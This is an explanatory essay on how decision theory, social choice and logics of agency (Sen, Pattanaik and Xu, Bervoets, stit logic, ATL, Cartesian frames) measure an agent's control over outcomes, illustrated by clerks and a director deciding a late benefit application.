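# Measuring an agent's control over the rules it applies or sets

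## The same action with different alternatives

Control over a result is the ability both to bring it about and to prevent it. Decision theory, game theory and logic offer ways to measure how much control an agent has, where an agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person or an organisation. Measuring control requires knowing what else an agent could have done as well as what it did, because two agents can take the same action when only one of them had an alternative. Control is harder to attribute when one agent writes a rule and another applies it. If an official turns down an application because the regulations require it, control may lie with the official, with whoever wrote the regulations, or partly with each.

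In *The Standard of Living*, the economist Amartya Sen (1985) described two people who are starving and equally undernourished. One is very poor and has nothing to eat. The other is religious and has chosen to go without food. Only the religious person is fasting, because fasting means going hungry when one could have eaten. Looking only at what they ate, or at what hunger had done to their bodies, would not reveal this difference.

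Sen used two terms to describe what a standard of living consists of. A functioning is something a person achieves, such as being well nourished. A capability is the set of functionings really open to a person. The two hungry people share a functioning but differ in capability, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* explains that this difference matters whether or not people take up the options they have. Sen (1987) later added a notation for this difference in *Freedom of Choice*. The expression x/S means choosing x from a set of options S. If S shrinks to a smaller set T that still contains x, a person who continues to do x is now doing x/T instead of x/S.

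Sen argues that removing options a person would not have chosen can leave that person less free, even if the options were worth nothing to them. Much of economics has assumed that unchosen options don't matter. Standard consumer theory values a budget set (all the bundles of goods a person can afford) by the bundle the person picks from it, so removing every other bundle leaves the consumer exactly as well off. Sen objects that this confuses what freedom is worth with how much of it there is. In the 1985 lectures, he is fairly cautious about worth, claiming only that it is "not absurd" to see some loss in living standard when the unchosen options disappear. The point about amount is much harder to deny, and it is all that a measure of control needs.

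However, the notation leaves very little to compare across option sets. Economists usually expect that someone who picks x from a large set will still pick x from a smaller set that contains it. Sen imagines a reader who prefers *The Times* to any other newspaper and to no newspaper. If the government banned every other paper, this reader might well give up newspapers altogether. This would violate the condition if reading *The Times* is the same option before and after the ban. If it counts as two different options, the reader doesn't violate the condition, but only because no option ever belongs to two different sets and so the condition rules nothing out. It seems better to record both the action and the option set, but separately.

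### Cases, rules and roles

A case is a situation that calls for a decision, such as an application for a benefit. An action is what an agent does in a case, and the agent's option set contains every action it could have chosen at that point.

It seems right that an agent's option set should include only what the agent could actually have done with the means at hand, which may be much less than the regulations allow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives the example of a citizen who has every legal right to vote but lives 200 kilometres from the nearest polling station and has no means of getting there. Voting is not a real option for this citizen, even though nobody would stop them. Someone else may live close to a polling station but risk violence for using it. This case is more debatable, since a dangerous option is still an option in some sense.

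A rule, or policy, is a function that gives an action for every type of case. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) likewise defines a deterministic policy (one that leaves nothing to chance) as a function from states to actions. It also counts the possible policies. With m actions and n types of case there are mⁿ, because each type can receive any of the m actions independently of the others. People would ordinarily call "refuse late applications" a rule, but it gives no action for applications that arrive on time, so it becomes a rule in the strict sense only when somebody specifies actions for the remaining types of case.

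Option sets can contain rules as well as actions. A rule-writer chooses which rule will govern a class of cases, and a rule-applier acts in a particular case that the rule covers. One person can hold both roles. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002), a study of how computers changed large public agencies, quotes the political scientist Michael Lipsky, who argued that the routines of officials who deal with the public face to face "effectively become the public policies they carry out". For example, an official who is free to accept late applications but rejects every one for years has more or less written a rule.

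### The benefits office

Suppose an office handles applications for a benefit. Each application arrives on time or late, with or without documents, which makes four types. We assume these are equally likely. The office can grant or refuse each application. A rule assigns one of these two actions to each type, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules, from "grant everything" to "refuse everything".

The office's director picks "refuse late applications" and completes the rule by granting every application that arrives on time, with or without documents. The table shows this rule next to another of the sixteen rules.

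| Type of application | Director's rule: refuse late applications | Another possible rule: refuse undocumented applications |
|---|---|---|
| On time, documented | Grant | Grant |
| On time, undocumented | Grant | Refuse |
| Late, documented | Refuse | Grant |
| Late, undocumented | Refuse | Refuse |

Suppose the office refuses a late application that came with all its documents, and that this is a bad outcome because the documents show that the applicant needed the money and met every condition except the deadline. You cannot tell from the refusal letter alone which rule the office applied, since "refuse everything" would have led to the same letter. Nor can you tell what the clerk who handled the file was able to do. That depends on how the office works, which differs across the example's three variants.

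**The bound clerk.** The clerk's software allows only the decision that the rule requires. For this application, the screen offers only "refuse", and the clerk confirms it. In this example, the clerk has no way around this, such as changing the date on the file, passing the file to a colleague or leaving the application undecided.

The **free clerk** has the same rule on the desk but can grant or refuse an application regardless of what the rule prescribes. The software accepts either answer, and nobody punishes the clerk for departing from the rule. This clerk refuses the application too.

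In the signature variant, the director moves first and chooses whether a grant needs one signature, the clerk's, or two, the clerk's and then a supervisor's. The clerk sees this choice and then signs or declines. If two signatures are required and the clerk has signed, the supervisor sees both earlier moves and also signs or declines. The grant is refused if a required signature is missing. The deadline rule still exists, but the clerk and the supervisor are as free to depart from it as the free clerk is.

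In the signature variant, the refusal can happen in three ways: the director asks for one signature and the clerk declines; the director asks for two and the clerk declines; or the director asks for two, the clerk signs, and the supervisor declines. The applicant gets the same letter each time.

Bovens and Zouridis's history of Dutch student grants describes something close to all three variants in a single agency. At first, officials had enormous leeway. The head of the department occasionally saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could afford to pay for an education. The main check was that line managers had to sign off on decisions. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, and by the early 1980s an official could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposed decision. Under a new Student Finance Act in 1986, staff typed in the forms, the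 computer decided, and a person assessed the application only if the student lodged an objection.

The official of the early 1980s is hard to classify. Formally, this was a free clerk, responsible for assessing each application, but according to Bovens and Zouridis, the official merely pressed a button to accept. Whether "reject" was really in the option set depends on facts that an organisation chart does not show, such as how much time officials had to look at a file and what happened to those who overrode the machine.

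A bound clerk may still have some control over the outcome. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) revisited agencies of this kind in *Automated Discretion* and reported that, where the law is complex, staff can manipulate the information they enter into the system. A clerk can in effect grant a late application by entering a false date. The same agency can also make both kinds of decision. In 2014 the computer decided 77% of Dutch child benefit applications. Civil servants handled the rest, which either posed a possible fraud risk or had an international aspect and too little information in the database.

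The same two studies also suggest that a real rule-writer may be a whole team of programmers whom no applicant ever meets. Zouridis and colleagues argue that discretion in these agencies has shifted from case managers to the people who translate legislation into software. Those people have to decide what vague terms mean, and they can get it wrong. Bovens and Zouridis mention that the designers of the student finance system built one reading of the travel expenses scheme into its algorithm, and that the administrative court did not accept this reading. The benefits office is simpler because it has one director, and the bound clerk's software carries out the director's rule exactly.

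### Causing the refusal and deserving blame

Both the bound clerk and the free clerk helped to bring about the refusal, so both are causally responsible for it, but this does not settle whether either is morally responsible or to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes causal responsibility from moral responsibility, which concerns whether a person stands in the right relation to an action to answer for it. Blame is a further response that may follow once we judge that someone is morally responsible for something bad. A young child can cause damage without meeting the general requirements for moral responsibility. An adult may cause an explosion by flipping a switch, but blame seems out of place if the adult had no reason to expect one.

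The child lacks certain general capacities and the adult at the switch lacks knowledge, but the bound clerk may have both. This clerk may understand the rule, think it a bad one, and know what the refusal will do to the applicant. The clerk has no alternative, however, and many philosophers have held that responsibility requires one. To isolate that factor, assume that everyone in the office is a competent adult who knows what a late, documented application is and what refusing one means. Any difference between the two clerks then has to come from what each was able to do.

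A set of measures should help us answer three questions about each person in this office: what they could have done, how much control over the refusal that gave them, and what that control implies about their responsibility. The first is the most straightforward, although in the signature variant the answer depends on what other people do. To answer the second, we also need to know which of the person's options would have changed the applicant's result. Knowing how much control someone had does not automatically tell us how responsible they were. The director had sixteen rules to choose from but may never have seen the application, while the free clerk had only two actions but had the file open on the desk. It is not obvious which of them had more control over this refusal, and it is even less obvious that the one with more control deserves more of the blame.

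## Counting and ranking the options an agent had

The simplest way to compare what two agents could have done is to count their options. The bound clerk had one option, "refuse", and the free clerk had two, "grant" and "refuse", so the free clerk had more choice even though both refused the application. The economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu proved that anyone who accepts three fairly innocent-looking conditions has to compare options this way, even though counting seems crude.

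Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, compared finite option sets by how much freedom of choice they offer. Write A ≿ B if set A offers at least as much freedom as set B, A ≻ B if it offers more, and A ∼ B if the two offer the same amount. The ranking has to be transitive: if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C. The three conditions, or axioms, are:

- Indifference between no-choice sets: {x} ∼ {y} for any options x and y. Someone with only one option has no freedom of choice, whatever the option is.
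- Strict monotonicity: {x, y} ≻ {x} for any two different options. Having two options is better than having just one of them.
- Independence: if x is in neither A nor B, then A ≿ B exactly when A ∪ {x} ≿ B ∪ {x}. Adding the same new option to both sets, or taking it away from both, never changes their order.

The theorem is that only one transitive ranking satisfies all three, and it ranks sets by their number of options.

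The proof starts with two sets of the same size, {a, b} and {c, d}. Indifference gives {a} ∼ {c}, and adding b to both gives {a, b} ∼ {c, b}. Indifference also gives {b} ∼ {d}, and adding c to both gives {b, c} ∼ {d, c}. So {a, b} ∼ {c, d} by transitivity. Similar swaps extend the result to larger sets of equal size. If A is larger than B, then A has a subset F with as many options as B, so F ∼ B. For any option f in F and any option g in the rest of A, monotonicity gives {f, g} ≻ {f}. Adding the other members of F to both sides gives F ∪ {g} ≻ F. Adding the rest of A in the same way gives A ≻ F, and therefore A ≻ B.

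Monotonicity alone ranks the free clerk, who could grant or refuse, above the clerk who could only refuse ({grant, refuse} ≻ {refuse}). If we put rules and actions into one pool of options, the theorem also ranks the director, who had sixteen rules to choose from, above the free clerk. The theorem only gives an order, so it doesn't show that the director had eight times as much freedom.

### Where counting goes wrong

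Suppose the office replaces the "refuse" button with two buttons, "refuse by letter" and "refuse by email". The free clerk now has three options instead of two, but seems to have gained almost no control. Worse, indifference and independence together imply that a clerk who can only refuse, by letter or by email, has as much freedom as a clerk who can either grant or refuse. By indifference, {refuse by letter} ∼ {grant}, and by independence the two sets stay equally ranked when "refuse by email" is added to both. But the email button adds almost nothing for someone who could already refuse and a great deal for someone who could only grant, a difference that independence rules out.

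Options that nobody would want are also a problem. Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001), in *Ranking Sets of Objects*, report an objection from Sen, who imagined being allowed to go home from the office only by hopping on one leg, or only by walking. He thought it absurd to say that he has as much "effective freedom" in the first case as in the second, so he rejected indifference between no-choice sets. Barberà and colleagues point out that similar reasoning counts against monotonicity, because someone who can already walk home gains little from permission to hop.

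I​f the aim is to measure control, Sen's objection to the indifference axiom seems weaker to me than it is for freedom.

A clerk whose software offers only "grant" has no more control over what happens to applicants than the bound clerk, though the job may be more pleasant.

Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, tested how much each axiom contributes by weakening it. If adding a second option must not reduce freedom but need not increase it, one further ranking becomes possible, in which all sets tie. If independence covers adding options but not removing them, the possible rankings also include counting up to some ceiling, beyond which extra options make no difference. All of these are still forms of counting, so Foster concludes that indifference between no-choice sets is the key axiom. This is awkward because that axiom looks the most plausible for control. Foster regards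 the weaker independence condition as uncontroversial, but the email button is a counterexample to it too, because that argument only adds an option. Someone who wants to keep indifference and discount near-duplicates should probably give up both forms of independence.

### Repairs and what they cost

One repair is to sort options into groups of similar ones and count the groups. The two ways of refusing then form a single group, so the clerk's count returns to two. But somebody has to decide what counts as similar. Of the director's sixteen rules, eight grant late, documented applications and eight refuse them. If rules are similar when they treat this applicant alike, the director has two groups, the same as the free clerk, but if they have to treat all four types of application alike, the director has sixteen. The groups will also overlap unless similarity is transitive, and it often isn't.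 An award of £500 is much like one of £501, which is much like one of £502, and so on up to £5,000, which is not much like £500.

In *Freedom of Choice*, Klemisch-Ahlert (1993) proposed comparing the range of the options instead of their number, and also studied how to settle conflicts between the two. Near-duplicates add little to the range, so this measure handles them well. But if only range matters, a clerk who can award any sum from nothing to £500 has no more freedom of choice than one who can award only nothing or £500.

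Other repairs use preferences. Peter Jones and Robert Sugden called an option significant if some reasonable person in the agent's position would like it best in the set. They proposed that adding a significant option increases freedom and adding an insignificant one leaves it unchanged. Barberà and colleagues show that this clashes with indifference between no-choice sets. Suppose every reasonable person would rather walk than hop. Then {walk, hop} ≻ {hop}, because walking is significant, and {walk} ∼ {walk, hop}, because hopping is insignificant. Indifference between no-choice sets gives {hop} ∼ {walk}, because each set has only one option. Together, these imply that {walk, hop} offers more freedom than itself, a contradiction.

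Pattanaik and Xu later avoided the contradiction by counting only the options that some reasonable person might choose from the set. This has the strange consequence that adding an option can lower the count. Suppose each of three options would be some reasonable person's favourite, and a fourth is added that every reasonable person prefers to all of them. The count falls from three to one, even though the agent can still do everything they could do before, though the choice may have become less interesting.

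Foster's own proposal, effective freedom, starts from a list of preferences the agent might turn out to have. Set A offers at least as much effective freedom as set B if, under every preference on the list, the best option in A is at least as good as the best in B. Foster's example is Kamala, a film fan who sometimes wants dancing and sometimes wants fights. A choice between the film with the most dancing and the film with the most fighting gives her more effective freedom than a choice between two films in the middle, because she gets a better film whatever her mood. Counting the options would rank the two choices equally. However, Foster's proposal can't rank many pairs of sets, such as one containing only the dance film and one containing only the fight film.

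Foster fills these gaps by giving each set a score, which is the number of options in the whole pool that the set can match or beat under every preference on the list. If the list includes every possible preference, the score is the number of options in the set. If the list has only one preference, the score depends only on the set's best option, as in standard consumer theory.

At that second extreme, if the clerk in the benefits office is certain to prefer refusing, {refuse} and {grant, refuse} both score two. The bound clerk then ties with the free clerk, and the scores no longer reflect the difference between starving and fasting. Using reasonable people's preferences instead of the clerk's helps only if a reasonable clerk might have granted the application. If an application is plainly fraudulent and no reasonable clerk would grant it, the two clerks tie again. Yet a free clerk who did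 grant it would be an obvious candidate for blame, so a measure of control that is meant to bear on responsibility has to include options that nobody should take.

### Which rankings people use

In *Freedom Counts*, Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2023) asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare sets of options. Participants read about two men who needed the same low-risk operation and had to choose a hospital to recover in. The men's insurance plans covered different hospitals, and each hospital had one rating for its staff and one for its comfort. For each pair of plans, participants judged which man had more freedom of choice, which hospital was best, and which plan was better all things considered.

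Of the 15 pairs, three compared one hospital with another, seven added a hospital to an existing plan, three compared a plan with three hospitals with a plan with one better hospital, and two compared plans of equal size, with two or three hospitals each. The table gives the answers about freedom for six pairs. "80/75" means 80% for staff and 75% for comfort.

| First plan | Second plan | First has more freedom | Second has more freedom | Same |
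|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80/80 | 60/60 | 42.2% | 2.7% | 55.0% |
| 69/91, 71/89 | The same two and 70/90 | 6.1% | 72.9% | 21.0% |
| 70/90, 71/89 | The same two and 80/75 | 7.0% | 75.3% | 17.7% |
| 70/90, 71/89 | The same two and 20/30 | 14.9% | 55.2% | 29.9% |
| 70/70, 50/71, 72/65 | 81/92 | 68.5% | 24.0% | 7.5% |
| 80/75, 80/80 | 80/75, 70/90 | 21.6% | 15.8% | 62.6% |

Most participants agreed with the counting approach in all six cases. Support was narrowest for the principle that all sets with only one option offer equal freedom, as 42% agreed with Sen that a better single option means more freedom. Almost as many participants thought that a third, very similar hospital added freedom (73%) as thought so of a clearly different one (75%). They were more doubtful that the terrible hospital added freedom, and 15% thought that it reduced the patient's freedom.

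Ferreira and colleagues then matched each participant to whichever of 23 ranking rules best fitted their answers. For freedom, 68% fitted counting or a close variant, including 38% who fitted plain counting. Only 11% fitted rules based on the best hospital, and 3% rules based on the preferences a reasonable person might have. On average, participants departed from their assigned rule in about three of the 15 comparisons. After adjusting for differences between the samples, the share in the counting family ranged from 57% in Japan and China to 81% in Portugal.

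Judgements about which plan was better overall were quite different, with only 16% fitting the counting family and 37% fitting rules based on the best hospital. For example, most people thought that three mediocre hospitals gave more freedom than one good one, but 72.5% thought the plan with the good one was better. People seem to separate how much freedom someone has from how much it is worth, but they still give it some value. Among participants who saw at least one plan as offering more freedom but no better hospital, 85% preferred such a plan overall at least once. Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025) published a revised version of *Freedom counts* in the *European Economic Review*, with the same sample and the same main conclusions.

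These judgments are good evidence of how people use the phrase "freedom of choice" for small sets, but weaker evidence about control, partly because participants were judging insurance plans and partly because each patient could simply have any hospital on his plan.

### When an option does not settle the outcome

In the signature variant, the clerk can sign or decline whether the director asks for one signature or two, so the clerk has two options either way. But when two signatures are needed, the supervisor can still refuse a grant the clerk has signed. Barberà and colleagues credit the economist Kaushik Basu with first raising this kind of problem. In a small market, a consumer who tries to buy something different may shift prices enough to make it unaffordable. The consumer's budget set may therefore include things the consumer can't actually buy.

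In *Freedom of Choice in a Social Context* (2006), Sebastian Bervoets responded by ranking game forms instead of option sets. A game form lists the players, the moves open to each and the outcome of every combination of moves, but leaves out what the players want. In one example, someone walks in a forest every weekend, and a new law lets the neighbours hunt there. The walker has lost no options, but now risks being shot on a walk. Other people's options can also help. If doctors gain permission to practise modern medicine, their patients may live longer without gaining any options themselves.

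Bervoets offered two rankings that use the person's preferences. Max compares game forms by the best outcome the person could end up with. MaxMin finds the worst outcome each option could lead to and takes the best of these. Bervoets (2007), in *Freedom of Choice as Control over Outcomes*, dropped preferences and proposed CardMin, which counts the different outcomes each option could lead to, depending on what others do, and takes the smallest count. A lower number means more control. Bervoets (2009), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Predictability of Outcomes in an Interactive Setting*, extended CardMin to any number of players and added CardMax, which takes the largest count instead. A lower number is again better.

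The next table applies these measures to the office, assuming that the director has already moved and that the clerk would rather grant the application.

| Clerk | Number of options | Max | MaxMin | CardMin | CardMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound clerk | 1 | Refusal | Refusal | 1 | 1 |
| Free clerk, or one signature required | 2 | Grant | Grant | 1 | 1 |
| Two signatures required | 2 | Grant | Refusal | 1 | 2 |

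The clerk in the bottom row can block a grant but not make one, so intuitively that clerk should rank between the other two. No column gives this ranking. Max does not account for the supervisor's power to refuse, and MaxMin ranks the clerk level with the bound clerk. If the clerk preferred refusing, Max and MaxMin would both rank all three equally. CardMin ranks them equally whatever the clerk prefers, because each has at least one option with a certain result. CardMax even ranks the bound clerk above the clerk who needs a second signature.

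CardMin and CardMax measure how predictable an outcome is, as the title of the 2009 paper suggests, and a clerk bound by rules can predict an outcome perfectly while having no say in it. Bervoets concedes that CardMin is unsatisfactory when nobody else has a choice to make, because it then ranks a person who can pick any of a hundred certain outcomes no higher than a person who faces just one.

Rommeswinkel (2021) instead uses a quantity from information theory to measure how closely players' outcomes depend on their strategies. *A new approach to procedural freedom in game forms* lists separately the outcomes each person can actively determine and those they can actively exclude. If only one signature is required, the clerk can determine or exclude either a grant or a refusal. If two are required, the clerk can still determine a refusal and exclude a grant, but can't determine a grant or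 exclude a refusal.

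## Ability and control as ensuring and preventing results

When a grant needs signatures from both a clerk and a supervisor, the clerk's signature could lead to a grant. But few people would say that the clerk is able to grant the application, because the supervisor can still decline. Ability seems to require more than possibility. The philosopher Anthony Kenny argued for this in the 1970s with two examples, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses in its entry on abilities.

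Kenny argued against the idea that you are able to do something if you do it in at least one possible world. A possible world is a complete way things could have gone, and the worlds that count are those that share certain facts with ours. If this idea were right, ability would obey the same principles as possibility. One principle is that whatever actually happens is possible. But a hopeless darts player may hit the bull once in a lifetime without being able to hit it. Another principle is that if "A or B" is possible, then A is possible or B is. But you are able to pick a card that is red or black from a face-down pack without being able to pick either colour on request.

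The darts example is less serious, because some logics of possibility drop the first principle, and ability could follow one of those. Ordinary speech also tends to count lucky successes as abilities, since "she can't hit the board with this throw, but she will" sounds like a contradiction. The card example is more serious, because the second principle holds even in the weakest standard logic of possibility. In any world where you pick a red or black card, you pick a red card or you pick a black one.

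Mark Brown's answer uses sets of worlds instead of single worlds. You are able to do A if there is a suitable set of worlds in which you do A throughout. For example, in all the worlds in which you pick the top card, you pick a red or black card, but you pick a red card only in some of them and a black card only in others. Santorio (2025), in *Ability Modals as Causal Modals*, keeps single worlds and adds a presupposition to "can", roughly that some state of the person is causally sufficient for the act. Both proposals require something that suffices for the result.

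### Choices that work against every reply

A game form supplies suitable sets of worlds. Fix one agent's choice and let everyone else's choices vary. An agent is effective for a set of outcomes S if the agent has some choice that leads to an outcome in S whatever the others do. Writing o(a, e) for the outcome when the agent chooses a and the others reply with e, this becomes:

∃a ∀e: o(a, e) ∈ S

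The order of the two quantifiers matters. Here the reply is the order of the cards. For every order, some position holds a red card (26 positions do), but no position holds a red card in every order, so you are not effective for drawing red. Every position holds a red or black card in every order, so you are effective for drawing one or the other, as Kenny thought.

Two agents who choose independently can't be effective for opposite results. Suppose the clerk had a choice that guaranteed an application would be granted, and the director had one that guaranteed it would be refused. Because they choose independently, they could both make those choices, and the office would have to both grant and refuse the application.

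### Seeing to it

Effectivity concerns what an agent could do. Stit logic ("stit" is short for "sees to it that") also describes what an agent does. Ramírez Abarca (2023), in *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility*, starts with moments and with histories, which are complete courses of events. Many histories can run through one moment. An agent's available actions divide those histories into groups, one for each action. The agent's action determines which group contains the actual history, but not which history in that group is the actual one.

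The first stit operator, named after Brian Chellas, uses only this division. Agent α sees to it that φ, written [α]φ, if φ holds in every history in the group that α has chosen. Consider the clerk's moment after the director has asked for two signatures. Three histories run through it:

- h₁: the clerk declines, so the office refuses.
- h₂: the clerk signs and the supervisor declines, so the office refuses.
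- h₃: the clerk and the supervisor both sign, so the office grants.

The clerk's two groups are {h₁} and {h₂, h₃}. In h₁ the clerk sees to it that the office refuses. In h₂ the office also refuses, but the clerk has not seen to it, because the same group contains h₃, in which the office does not refuse.

The lucky darts player is in the same position as the clerk in h₂. She hits the bull, but her throw could have gone elsewhere, so she doesn't see to it that she hits. The operator ◇ means "in some history through this moment". *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic* (2022) uses the term causal ability for ◇[α]φ, which means that α could see to it that φ. Anyone who sees to something therefore has the causal ability to do so, but φ can come about without anyone having the ability to guarantee it.

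An awkward consequence of the Chellas operator is that everybody sees to φ if it holds in every history through a moment, because φ then holds in every group. Once the director has fixed the rule and the software enforces it, every history through the bound clerk's moment ends in a refusal, so both the clerk and a passer-by see to the refusal under this operator.

The deliberative operator, developed by Franz von Kutschera and John Horty, removes this consequence by adding a second condition. Agent α deliberatively sees to it that φ if [α]φ is true and φ fails in at least one history through the moment. This is written [α]φ ∧ ¬□φ, where □φ means that φ holds in every history through the moment. The free clerk who refuses meets both conditions, while the bound clerk fails the second. Anyone with only one available action cannot meet both, because that action's group contains every history,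 so φ would have to hold in all of them and fail in one. *Tracking and managing deemed abilities* (Troquard 2021) uses a different logic of agency but has a similar axiom, that nobody brings about a tautology.

This operator's requirement that φ could have failed is fairly weak, because the failure may depend on somebody else. When two signatures are needed, a clerk who declines deliberatively sees to the refusal, since the office grants in h₃, but could not have guaranteed a grant. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) notes that philosophers who ask what a person can have a duty to do often strengthen ability by adding either that the duty might go unmet or that the agent is able to leave it unmet. Control is more demanding than the ability to refrain, because it includes the ability to prevent the result. A clerk who signs refrains from seeing to a refusal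 but does not prevent one.

### Plans with several moves

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) extends the same idea to sequences of moves. Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman developed it to analyse systems whose parts interact. Its models are concurrent game structures. *Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information* (Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues, 2019) describes these as systems in which each agent picks one of the actions available to it in the current state, and the combination of actions determines the next state. An agent with only one available action in a state is in effect waiting for the others.

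A strategy specifies an agent's action in every state. For a group of agents Γ, the formula ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩φ is true in a state if the members of Γ have strategies that make φ true in every course of events that could follow, whatever the other agents do. The formula φ can describe the future, for example "the office eventually grants the application" or "the office never grants it".

The next table applies this operator to the signature variant. It lists the results that each person can guarantee alone at each point.

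| Person | Before the director moves | After the director asks for one signature | After the director asks for two | After the clerk signs the first of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Clerk | Refusal | Grant or refusal | Refusal | Neither |
| Supervisor | Neither | Neither | Refusal | Grant or refusal |

Before the director moves, nobody controls the outcome alone. The clerk and the supervisor control it together, since they can agree to sign whatever the director asks for, or the clerk can decline. The director and the clerk also control it together, because the director can ask for one signature. The director and the supervisor can together guarantee a refusal but not a grant.

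Control can also arise later, and who gains it can depend on earlier choices. If the director asks for one signature, the clerk gains control. If the director asks for two and the clerk signs, the supervisor gains it. If the director asks for two and the clerk declines, the office refuses the application, and no one has controlled the outcome alone at any point.

### Control in a matrix

A matrix makes these abilities easier to calculate. In *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) define a Cartesian frame over a set of possible worlds W as a triple (A, E, ·). The rows of the matrix are the agent's possible choices, A, and the columns are the possible states of the environment, E. The entry a·e is the world that results from choice a in environment e. The environment covers everything outside the agent, including other people and their choices. The worlds can be as coarse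 as we like, so for the benefits office we need only two, "grant" and "refusal".

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out definitions of control for these frames in slides with the same title. For a frame C, Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, defined three collections of sets of worlds:

- Ensure(C) contains each set S for which the agent has a choice a that puts a·e inside S, whatever e is.
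- Prevent(C) contains each set S for which the agent has a choice a that keeps a·e outside S, whatever e is.
- Ctrl(C) contains the sets that belong to both collections, so it is Ensure(C) ∩ Prevent(C).

Ensuring S is the same as being effective for S. An agent controls S if one row of the matrix lies entirely inside S and another lies entirely outside it.

An agent with a single row a controls nothing, provided that the matrix has at least one column e. If the agent can ensure S, then a·e is in S, and if it can prevent S, then a·e is not in S. The agent can't do both, so no set is in Ctrl(C).

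Having more than one row is not enough for control either. The earlier clerk, whose only buttons are "refuse by letter" and "refuse by email", has two identical rows if the worlds are just "grant" and "refusal". Garrabrant and colleagues treat frames as equivalent when they differ only in duplicate rows or columns, so this clerk in effect has one row. If the worlds also record how the news arrives, the clerk controls whether it comes by email but not whether the office refuses. The measure therefore avoids the problem that the email button caused for counting options, because it needs no separate judgement about which options are similar. Someone still has to decide which differences between worlds to record.

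### Who controls the refusal

For the late application with all its documents, the director's sixteen rules reduce to two choices once we remove duplicates: a rule that grants it and a rule that refuses it. The bound clerk can only confirm the result the rule gives.

| Bound clerk's choice | Director's rule grants | Director's rule refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm | Grant | Refusal |

This clerk has a single row and so controls nothing. The director's frame is the transpose of the clerk's matrix. It has two rows, one containing only "grant" and one containing only "refusal", so the director controls the outcome.

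The free clerk sees the rule before acting, and so has four strategies.

| Free clerk's strategy | Director's rule grants | Director's rule refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Always grant | Grant | Grant |
| Always refuse | Refusal | Refusal |
| Follow the rule | Grant | Refusal |
| Defy the rule | Refusal | Grant |

The first row guarantees a grant and the second guarantees a refusal, so the free clerk controls the outcome. The director now chooses between the two columns. Each column contains both a grant and a refusal, so the director can't ensure or prevent either result.

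No arrangement of the office could have given both the director and the clerk control over this application. Garrabrant (2020), in *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, notes that if an agent can ensure a result, its environment can't prevent it, by the same argument that ruled out opposite guarantees in a game form. When the software stops binding the clerk, control passes entirely from the director to the clerk, which seems too abrupt. If the clerk has followed every rule for twenty years, the director's choice of rule matters a great deal to the applicant, but the director still has no control by this measure.

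Control can also come from combining the power to choose a procedure with the power to act under it, even if neither gives control alone. Suppose a clerk can refuse alone under the first procedure but needs a second signature to grant, and can grant alone under the second but needs a second signature to refuse. The clerk doesn't control the outcome under either procedure, but a clerk who may also choose the procedure does, by using the first to refuse and the second to grant. A director who chose the procedure but left the signing to others would not control the outcome. Garrabrant originally claimed that an agent who chooses between two frames, and then acts in the chosen one, controls only what it would control in one frame or the other. Ramana Kumar refuted this in a comment with a pair of two-by-two matrices that have the same pattern as these procedures, and Garrabrant withdrew the claim.

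All of these calculations take the rows as given, but deciding what counts as a row can be difficult. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar difficulty using an example from Keith Lehrer. Someone with a pathological aversion to small red sweets would succeed in taking one if they chose to, but they can't bring themselves to choose it. The example is a problem for the view that you are able to do whatever you would do if you tried. One reply is that you are able to do something if there is a practically available action by which you would do it. The encyclopedia objects that this leaves "practically available" unexplained, and the rows of a matrix need the same explanation. If a clerk is too frightened of the director to press "grant", somebody has to decide whether "always grant" is a row before calculating the clerk's control.

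### Knowing which choice works

An agent may have a choice that guarantees a result without knowing which choice it is. Schwarz (2020), in *Ability and possibility*, describes Maisy, who wants to open a safe but doesn't know the combination. She is able to dial the right digits, and doing so would open the safe, but it is natural to say that she can't open it.

Schwarz thinks that "can" has two readings here, effective and transparent. Maisy can open the safe in the effective sense, because some decision available to her would cause her to open it, but not in the transparent sense, because she doesn't know which decision that is. The two readings also let Schwarz answer Kenny while keeping single worlds. You can draw a red card from the pack in the effective sense, since there is a red card you could take. You can't do so in the transparent sense, though you can transparently draw a card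 that is red or black.

The transparent sense seems to be the one that matters for duties and blame. Suppose Maisy could prevent a tragedy by opening the safe. Schwarz argues that she has no obligation to open it and that we wouldn't blame her for leaving it shut, even though she knows some sequence of digits would work.

Stit logic can express the distinction by adding an operator K for what the agent knows. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts (full paper with proofs)* (2019) discusses one of Horty's puzzles, in which one person puts a coin on a table and hides it from a second person, who can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet. A correct bet wins €10, a wrong bet wins nothing, and not betting wins €5. If the coin shows heads, betting on heads guarantees €10, so the bettor has the causal ability to win €10. The bettor also knows that one of the bets would win (K◇[α]φ), but has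 no choice that they would know to be the winning one (◇K[α]φ). *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic* credits Jan Broersen with using this second formula to define epistemic ability. The bettor has the epistemic ability to win €5, by not betting.

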